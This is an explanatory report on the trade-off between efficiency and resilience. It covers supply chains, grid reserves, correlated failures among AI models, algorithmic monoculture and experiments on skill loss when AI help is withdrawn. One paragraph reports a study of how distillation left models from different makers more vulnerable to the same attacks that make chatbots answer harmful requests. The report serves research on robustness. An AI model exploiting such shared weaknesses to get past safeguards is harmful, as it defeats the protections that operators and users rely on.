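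If a fraction r of suppliers can produce and each link works with probability x, a given supplier delivers with probability xr. With n suppliers for each of m inputs, a firm can produce with probability (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ. Applying this formula tier by tier shows how failures accumulate along the chain.

In one example supply chain, each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each. If links between firms work 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce, no matter how many tiers the chain has. If links work 80% of the time, 92% of firms in the first tier can produce, but only 42% in the tenth and practically none in the fifteenth. In a very long chain, the share of firms producing drops from nearly 80% to zero when links work less than about 84% of the time. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. It appears only when products need more than one input supplied this way,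 because a firm with plenty of one part still stops if it lacks another.

A planner responsible for the whole network would never leave it near the precipice, since spending a little more there would make production far safer. Individual firms might leave it there, because each pays the full cost of strengthening its own links while some of the benefit goes to its customers and to their customers. A firm whose suppliers are already very reliable can also spend less on its links and still get its parts. In the model, there is a range of costs and profits for which firms that each act sensibly end up at the precipice together, though more profitable networks do not.

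A network on the edge of collapse is hard to recognize because it copes well with ordinary breakdowns. Strikes and late shipments happen all the time, but they hit different links, and firms work around them. The network collapses when something like a credit squeeze or an epidemic makes every link slightly worse at once.

An AI supplier could cause a shock of this kind. Suppose thousands of firms use the same model to read orders and check specifications, and an update makes it slightly more likely to misread them. Each firm sees one or two percent more deliveries go wrong, too few to alarm anyone. But that increase could push firms below the tipping point if they had let their links weaken to just above it.

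Real supply chains have features that make the fall less severe. Few have fifteen tiers of made-to-order parts, and real firms can change their investments after a shock, which the model doesn't allow. The paper's real cases support only the weaker claim that a local failure can spread. In March 2000, for instance, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant stopped production at the phone maker Ericsson, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

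Firms can also keep stock. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which firms hold stocks of perishable inputs and their productivity varies randomly. The economy can absorb shocks of a given size as long as stocks stay above a minimum level. If stocks are lower, shortages spread from firm to firm, and a large economy is almost certain to crash eventually. Total output swings more widely as stocks fall towards the minimum, and these wider swings could in principle serve as a warning.

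*Non-Equilibrium Economics*, a review from July 2026, suggests that firms might ignore the minimum level of stocks because crises are still extremely rare just above it, which tempts each firm to trim its stocks a little more. This argument does not come from the simulation, because Martin and colleagues left the cost of holding stocks out of their model. They did show that the fragile region disappears when firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them quickly. In the terms used for AI, high substitutability can replace some slack.

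Time can also serve as slack. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) examines delay. Suppose each train on a railway waits for its connections, and the timetable includes a five-minute buffer. If the latest connecting train is eight minutes late, the waiting train leaves three minutes late, plus any new delay of its own. Delays die out when the buffer is above a critical size, but grow without limit when it is below. A hospital or control room that uses AI to fill every spare minute of its staff's day is cutting the same kind of buffer, and may see little harm until the buffer falls below that size.

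*Non-Equilibrium Economics* describes its examples as toy models and acknowledges that "we have many more narratives than we have hard empirical evidence". Martin and colleagues do cite some evidence that slack protects output. In a study of French firms during the Covid-19 disruption, those with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output than the rest. The study doesn't show that any real economy has a sharp tipping point or that firms have drifted towards one.

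### Roads in 40 American cities

If greater efficiency always reduced resilience, the most efficient networks should be the most disrupted when something breaks. In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) compared the roads of 40 American urban areas. They built a traffic model from maps and census data, tuned it to recorded delays in 20 of the areas and checked it against the other 20, where its predictions were roughly right (a correlation of 0.63).

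One study of urban road networks measured efficiency by the hours that an average peak-time driver loses to traffic in a normal year. To measure resilience, it simulated how much delays would grow if traffic on a random 5% of road links slowed to one kilometre an hour and drivers took the fastest remaining routes. Delays rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56.0% in San Francisco, although the two cities have similar delays on a normal day. Traffic spread onto smaller roads in Los Angeles but piled up on the main highways in San Francisco.

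Across the 40 areas studied by Ganin and colleagues, normal delay and the extra delay caused by road failures had a correlation of 0.49, so cities with worse traffic on ordinary days also tended to lose more hours when roads failed. By these measures, efficiency and resilience tended to go together, although Ganin and colleagues conclude that they are not correlated. In exceptions such as Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville, traffic normally flows well but becomes congested under mild stress.

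The study probably found no trade-off because it measures efficiency by the quality of the service and not by its cost. A city with plenty of spare lanes has short delays on a normal day and room for diverted traffic when a bridge closes, but the delay figures leave out what taxpayers paid for those lanes. If the study had compared cost per journey, the spare lanes would have counted against efficiency, and a trade-off might have appeared.

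The same confusion can arise with AI. A hospital that uses AI to shorten its queues and one that uses it to employ fewer nurses both become more efficient, but only the first is likely to gain spare capacity for emergencies.

The study has other weaknesses as a test. It uses simulated road failures, and its model allows for rerouting but not for repairs. It also compares different cities at one moment, whereas the question about AI is what happens to one service as it changes. The study does, however, rule out the assumption that a network that runs smoothly must be fragile.

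### When the conflict returns

Some theorists hold that the trade-off is inescapable. Carlson and Doyle made the strongest claim in a later paper, *Complexity and robustness* (2002), which says that highly structured design and "robust yet fragile" behaviour are "inevitably intertwined". *Non-Equilibrium Economics* says more cautiously that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible.

Both positions are more convincing for a system that is already on what engineers call the frontier, the set of designs where improving one quality means giving up some of another. *Limits and trade-offs of topological network robustness* (Priester, Schmitt and Peixoto, 2014) calculated a frontier for networks that lose some of their nodes, either at random or because an attacker picks the best-connected ones. Networks built around a few hubs survived random losses best and attacks worst. When nodes had two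 links or fewer on average, the designs that were best against random losses had no robustness to attack. Adding links costs money, but it generally made networks more robust and eased the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

Most services operate inside their frontier, so they could become more resilient without becoming less efficient. A hospital might have two backup generators, one with a flat starter battery that nobody has checked for a year. A monthly test would cost almost nothing, save on repairs and double the hospital's protection. A conference paper, *Mitigating the Efficiency Resilience Tradeoff in Critical Infrastructure*, reports a similar result from simulations of infrastructure. Improving efficiency or resilience usually worsened the other, but managers could improve both by changing how they delivered the service. Because the strategies were hypothetical, the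 result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

AI could help a badly run service in this way, for instance by spotting the flat battery. It might also move the frontier, so that even a well-run service could do better. If AI gave the operator in the two-hazard example 1.25 units of protection for the price of one, the operator could divide it equally, 0.625 each, and lose 1.6 whichever hazard struck. That matches the expected loss of the old tuned design, but it no longer depends on getting the probabilities right. Alternatively, the operator could buy one unit as before, pay a fifth less and keep the old fragility.

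The AI can also fail, which adds a new hazard. If a fallback for it used up the extra 0.25, the operator would be no better protected against the original two hazards than at the start. AI expands the operator's options only if it adds more than its fallback uses.

The fallback may be expensive, because AI usually makes a service more complicated. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that engineers add complexity mostly to make systems robust, but that this complexity creates new fragility. Kott and Abdelzaher (2016), in *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks*, give the example of a power grid under sophisticated computer control, which performs better but may suffer a larger collapse that takes longer to repair. Neither paper measures how often the new fragility outweighs the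 added robustness.

Efficiency can also reduce variety. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warns that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technology lose the resilience that comes from a mix of crops and methods. The National Hurricane Center maintains this kind of variety by keeping older models alongside its AI. Efficiency may also reduce practice. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of skill loss, people keep more of their ability when the AI is sometimes unavailable.

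A grid operator's reserve shows how the conflict between efficiency and spare capacity returns after AI improves forecasts. Suppose the typical error in the demand forecast (its standard deviation) is 1,000 megawatts, errors follow a bell curve, and the operator keeps 3,000 megawatts of generation in reserve. Demand will exceed the forecast by more than the reserve in about one hour in 740. An AI model then cuts the typical error to 800 megawatts. If the operator keeps the same reserve, shortfalls become about fifteen times rarer.

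Reserve is expensive, and with the AI model 2,400 megawatts gives the same protection as 3,000 did before, so a cost-conscious operator cuts the reserve to 2,400. On normal days the grid is as safe as it was before and cheaper to run. If the model fails and the staff return to the old method, the typical error goes back to 1,000 megawatts. With only 2,400 megawatts in reserve, shortfalls are then six times as frequent as they were before the operator bought the AI. If the staff can no longer use the old method, shortfalls are more frequent still.

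## Measurements of whether AI models fail together

A grid operator that fears losing its AI forecast could buy a second one from another company. That would probably cost less than keeping human forecasters' skills current, and the second model could take over within seconds. How useful it is as a fallback depends on how often both models fail at the same time, which the operator can't learn from either model's record alone.

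If each of two models is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the failures instead have a shared cause, as in the earlier example of a main system and its backup, both are down together about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year.

A third model would hardly help. The shared cause would disable it along with the other two, so the time without any forecast can't fall below 0.1%. If failures were independent, a third model would cut that time to 0.0001%.

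*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for the probability that two models judging the same claims both err. If the models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this probability is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The first term is the probability if the errors were independent, and the second term accounts for their correlation.

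In the example above, a tenth of failures are shared, which amounts to a correlation of only 0.1. If each model erred 20% of the time, the same correlation would raise joint errors from 4% to 5.6%, a much smaller proportional increase than in that example. Critical services need components that rarely fail, and for those components even a weak correlation can remove most of the protection that a backup seems to offer.

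### A person and an AI checking the same work

The arithmetic also applies when one of the two components is a human. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses it to defend the use of imperfect AI in laboratories. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%, and an AI that spots 70% misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss a hazard only 6% of the time. A tired researcher on a night shift might spot half the hazards, and the same AI would then cut the misses from 50% to 15%.

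Radpour is right that an AI can be worse than a person and still be useful as a second check. But the 6% is a calculation, not a measurement. It multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. With the same individual miss rates, the pair could miss between 0% and 20% of hazards, depending on how many of the same ones they both overlook. An AI doesn't get tired, which is a good reason to expect some independence, but a wrongly labelled bottle could fool both.

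People can also become less independent by trusting the AI. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to it uncritically. Suppose the researcher accepts the AI's verdict without checking it in some cases and checks separately in the rest.

| Who checks | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20% |
| AI alone | 30% |
| Both, independently | 6% |
| Both, but the researcher defers half the time | 18% |
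| Both, but the researcher always defers | 30% |

A researcher who defers to the AI more than about 58% of the time misses more hazards than one who has no AI, even though the laboratory nominally still has two checks.

Replacing a person with an AI can reduce misses less than adding the AI as a second check. Suppose a better AI spots 90% of hazards. A manager who dismisses the researcher can truthfully report that misses have halved, from 20% to 10%, but keeping both, with independent checks, would have cut them to 2%. The laboratory is safer than before, but it has given up almost half of the possible improvement to save on wages, and it has no other check if the AI goes wrong.

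Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence than the multiplication because the study measured doctors and AI working together. It doesn't establish how independent the doctors would remain after years of using a tool that was usually right.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many organisations "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which leaves the whole crop vulnerable to the same disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm never breaks down.

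In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluators, who judge independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

An example shows how this can go wrong. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own evaluators rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm 70%. When either ranks someone else first, the excellent candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

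| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 44% if neither had adopted it, so the chance that either firm hires that candidate falls from 88% to 85%. This happens because the firm that chooses second now gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, whereas firms that judge separately can notice candidates the other has passed over.

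Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that there is always an algorithm with this effect when two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. The second is that a firm choosing after another does better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. Not every shared algorithm has this effect. In the example, one that ranked the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time would leave both firms better off.

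The losses may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models.

The same mechanism applies wherever one organisation can catch what another has missed, even among organisations that don't usually compete for a single prize, such as power companies and hospitals. For example, the bank sending a payment and the bank receiving it might both screen it for fraud. If each has its own system that catches 80% of frauds, and their misses are independent, 4% of frauds get through. If both then switch to the same model, which catches 90%, they miss the same frauds, so 10% get through even though each bank's own catch rate has improved.

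### How often models make the same mistake

The two banks might regain some independence by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They took pairs of models and looked only at the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from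 the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A hospital that used one as a backup for the other would have gained very little on those questions.

These percentages don't show how often both models are wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they may share fewer mistakes in total even if a larger proportion of them match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures joint failure separately from agreement on the same wrong answer. The distinction matters in a control room because an operator can notice a problem when two wrong forecasts differ, but identical wrong forecasts look like confirmation.

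Engineers had already met the same problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and each answer is chosen by a vote among the programs' outputs. In the 1986 Knight-Leveson experiment, 27 human programmers worked from one specification, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of the 69 programs the agents attempted, 48 passed an initial screening. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million test cases.

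Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points are nearly in a line.

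Having three programs vote still helped, cutting average failures from 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Some groups of three failed 419 times because at least two members had made the same mistake.

A shared cause of error limits how much adding more models helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models assessed the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), converts the number of judges (k) and the correlation (r) into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is 2.2 for these nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

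In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them. All 67 failed on 5.2%, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have scored 94.8%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on little more than 2%. Chen proves that error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often three or more models all fail on the same problem.

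When Chen asked 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each of them right, but every model failed on ten of them when the options were removed. With enough models choosing from a short list, one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. A control room rarely gets a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate the risk that every model fails. These results rest on few cases (17 mathematics problems and ten science questions), and answering test questions is different from operating a service.

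Forecasting is closer to a grid operator's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Excluding those questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

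The measure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two people who worked independently and answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, because their errors would be identical. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research and the comparison is rough.

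The combined forecasts of people on the same website were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, which is a more useful result for anyone planning a human fallback. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced these people after ChatGPT appeared, though the study was too small to rule it out. The models are also old, and the people were practised forecasters, unlike staff who have spent years accepting a machine's answers.

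### Why separate models share weaknesses

Some shared errors come from gaps in the data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by the training examples. Training several models on the same data can help if different runs make different mistakes, but it may not help if the data contain no example of the case that matters.

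Suppose a dangerous weather pattern occurs on average once in every thousand records. A set of 1,000 independent records has a 37% chance of containing no example. If it contains none, a company could train a hundred models on it and all of them might miss the pattern for that same reason. With 5,000 independent records, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%. Buying from a second supplier helps here only if that supplier has relevant data that the first lacks.

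Models can also inherit weaknesses through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, often more powerful, model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. In a group of ten smaller models, the number of attacks needed fell faster than the models' individual resistance, so testing one model at a time would have missed much of the change.

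The experiment tested attacks that make chatbots answer harmful requests, and the attackers had access to the models' inner workings. It shows that models with different names and makers can become more vulnerable to the same attack when they learn from the same source, but it does not measure how easily someone could disable two hospital systems.

### What the critics dispute

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect. Two of these critics helped develop the theory and measurements of monoculture. Nikhil Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan helped create the original hiring model.

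Kim's comparison with random guessing assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting and all questions equally hard, but real questions vary in both respects. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

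The results also depended on which models were included. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little in common, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as a hard one. Adding models from other companies revealed the similarities. On the leaderboard with more varied models, models still clustered by origin, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is real. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

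Another part of the overlap may come from the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended on one small model, and such a preference would not affect a forecast of electricity demand. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared pairs of models from a group of GPT-4.1 and two Claude models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, about twice the rate expected from each model's habits in choosing wrong answers. But each pair had only 14 or 15 questions that both models got wrong.

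A backup model can fail along with the main one simply because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, and each of two models gets half of those wrong and none of the easy ones. Each model is then wrong 5% of the time, and multiplying those rates would suggest that both are wrong 0.25% of the time. The actual figure is 2.5%, ten times higher, even with independent errors on the hard situations. Jo's method would correctly find no excess agreement here, but the operator would still have no correct answer in a quarter of the hard situations.

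The critique matters because the remedy depends on why models fail together. If they fail together because they learned from the same data, an operator may benefit from using a model trained on different data. If the situation is hard for any model, changing suppliers won't help much, and the money would be better spent on new sensors, larger reserves or people who can investigate.

Other criticisms concern fairness. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the worry that if all employers use one algorithm, it will shut some applicants out of every job. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so if three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They also doubt that monoculture gives applicants less control over their prospects.

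These replies are persuasive about hiring, where a job that one applicant loses goes to another. They don't apply to the reliability argument, because the total number of missed faults isn't fixed, and one control room missing a fault doesn't help another catch one.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm discards information that several would provide. They propose combining the algorithms into an ensemble that everyone can use, though they are unsure whether this is practical. An ensemble might give a critical service better answers, but if everyone rents it from the same company, it could also fail for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes problems such as discrimination easier to find and correct. The same could be true of technical faults because one repair would reach every user, although a bad update would also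 reach every user.

### What a second AI supplier is worth

A second supplier helps most when an outage or a withdrawn product affects only the first. The two suppliers need separate clouds and networks, and staff need to have practised the switch. The second supplier also needs enough spare computing capacity to serve customers who all arrive in the same hour. Tests of whether models make the same mistakes can't establish whether these conditions hold. Ron and colleagues, for instance, did not test network outages, and the simultaneous failures of chatbots are better evidence about those.

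A second model can also help detect silent degradation. If an update makes one model worse, its outputs will start to differ more often from those of a model that has not changed. The operator may not know which model is right, but a rising rate of disagreement is a reason to investigate. This works only if the second model runs regularly alongside the main one, which costs more than holding an unused contract for it.

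Pairing different models has a smaller and less predictable benefit against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and used readings of their internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy also mattered, so using a more different but less accurate model could cancel the gain.

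Those models made many mistakes. If two models each erred only 1% of the time, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint errors from about 0.37% to 0.27%. That reduction is useful, but the joint error rate would still be 27 times the 0.01% expected from independent models.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. A model that accepts both "demand will exceed 60 gigawatts" and "demand will not exceed 60 gigawatts" must be wrong about one of them. If two models do this, they share an error. The test can't detect models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

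Combining models' answers does not always help either. Chen found that majority votes among three models usually did worse than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. In one set of tests with models of similar quality, however, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. A cheap second model may therefore be good enough to keep a service running during an outage but a poor choice for overruling the main model.

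Using a second supplier's model may also protect against an attack designed for the first, but an operator cannot rely on this. Both models may have been trained to imitate a third model, so the same attack may work on both. An attacker could also mislead both forecasts without tampering with either model, by falsifying the readings from a meter they share. An older statistical program that used the same meter would be misled too, but an engineer who telephoned the substation might discover the problem.

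An operator can test a pair of models on its past emergencies and count how often both are wrong. Ordinary days are less informative because rare joint failures take a long time to show up. Even after 1,000 independent trials with no joint failure, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% estimated by multiplying the models' individual failure rates.

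## Experiments that take away or corrupt AI help

If a second AI model can fail along with the first, a service may have to fall back on its staff. Researchers can test how well people cope by randomly choosing who gets AI help, then taking the help away or adding errors to it. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them probably comes from the AI and not from the kind of people who like using it.

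People can do badly without AI for several reasons, though. Suppose the AI in a control room goes wrong on a cold evening and the person on shift sends out a bad forecast. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened to the forecaster | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Once forecast well by hand, but hasn't done it for five years | Regular practice |
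| Never learning | Joined after the AI arrived and has only ever approved its forecasts | Training without the AI |
| Loss of awareness | Still has the skill, but was only half watching and doesn't know the state of the grid | A more active part in the work during the shift |
| Misplaced trust | Could have made a better forecast, but believed the AI's | A way to tell when the AI is wrong |

Loss of awareness contributes to the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who take over a job after watching a machine do it tend to perform worse than people who were already doing it by hand. The operators in Bainbridge's paper who came in before their shift to get a feel for the plant were guarding against this problem.

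The four need different remedies, though it is easy to call them all "deskilling". For example, a refresher course would do little for a skilled operator who had stopped paying attention.

### Learning with an AI at hand

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The school had placed students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three ways to practise: with only books and notes, with the addition of a chat program much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of that program. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

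In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with no computer or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. For each program, the table shows the average score of the students without AI plus the program's estimated effect.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
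| Ordinary chat program | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the ordinary program scored about 50% higher in practice than students who never had AI, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutoring version avoided nearly all of this harm. It gave GPT-4 the correct solution and common student mistakes, with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

Bastani and colleagues think the ordinary program's users scored low on the exam mainly because they had used it as a crutch. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The program gave the right answer only about half the time, so the researchers also checked whether its mistakes explained the low scores. On exam problems that matched practice problems the program tended to reason wrongly about, its users did not do clearly worse than its overall effect would predict.

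The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, yet its users did no better in the exam than students with books, although they believed they had. A manager who judged trainees by their work with AI could easily conclude that they were ready to run the service without it.

Experienced adults can fail to learn in much the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly gave half the programmers an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

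The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap between programmers with and without AI was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Those without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. The programmers without AI probably learned to debug by fixing those errors. This is a problem for any service that wants its staff to correct the AI, because an assistant that prevents mistakes also takes away practice at fixing them.

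How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. A curious programmer might both ask more questions and learn more anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem. It randomly varied the cost of AI help for people solving logic puzzles, who used it more when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but people who were struggling may also have been more likely to ask.

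Some learners do better with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the group was still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant.

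These results may be compatible with the Turkish ones. In the mathematics classes, the AI could do exactly what the exam later asked students to do. The undergraduates most often asked it for explanations, spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, and were then tested on how well they knew the subject. If this difference explains the results, a trainee grid operator could safely ask an AI why a line overloads, but should work out the remedy alone. No experiment described here tested this in a control room.

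### When help disappears without warning

The Turkish students knew that an exam was coming, but an outage comes without warning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce that surprise in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 354 people online to solve fraction problems and randomly gave some of them an assistant that already had each answer, then removed it after twelve problems. On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

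This experiment excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI. The researchers therefore repeated it with 667 new people and checked everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Those who had lost the AI solved 71%, and the rest solved 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

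Six points is still a real loss after fifteen minutes, but it can't be deskilling in the usual sense, because nobody forgets how to subtract fractions that quickly. The people without AI had just worked through eleven problems themselves, while most of those with AI had asked for answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make people less willing to struggle. That may be right, but the participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything, and an operator facing a blackout has a much stronger reason to keep trying.

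People are sometimes no worse off after losing AI help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played a board game with AI help averaged 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for 100 people who played alone. In later rounds without help, the AI-assisted group had no reliable advantage. They rated their own success more highly, and those who had scored best with the AI tended to score worse without it. This overconfidence matters for critical services because people who think they can manage without AI have little reason to ask for training.

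### Airline pilots without their automation

The students and programmers in these trials were mostly learning something new. To find out what happens to a skill people already have, researchers need to study professionals, such as airline pilots, who learned to do the job by hand and then spent years with a machine doing it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Each flew with different combinations of automation switched on or off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

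The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, even though only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off. On arrival, pilots strayed more than ten knots from their assigned speed 8% of the time with full automation and 15% of the time on the basic instruments alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

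Pilots flew worst by hand when the automation was only partly off. In missed approaches, where the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle, compared with 2 of 32 on the basic instruments. With so few pilots, this only hints that a service which loses part of its AI could be harder to run than one that switches to manual altogether.

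Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and sets up each stage. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the whole exercise without a serious error.

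The researchers also created three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter wrong | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

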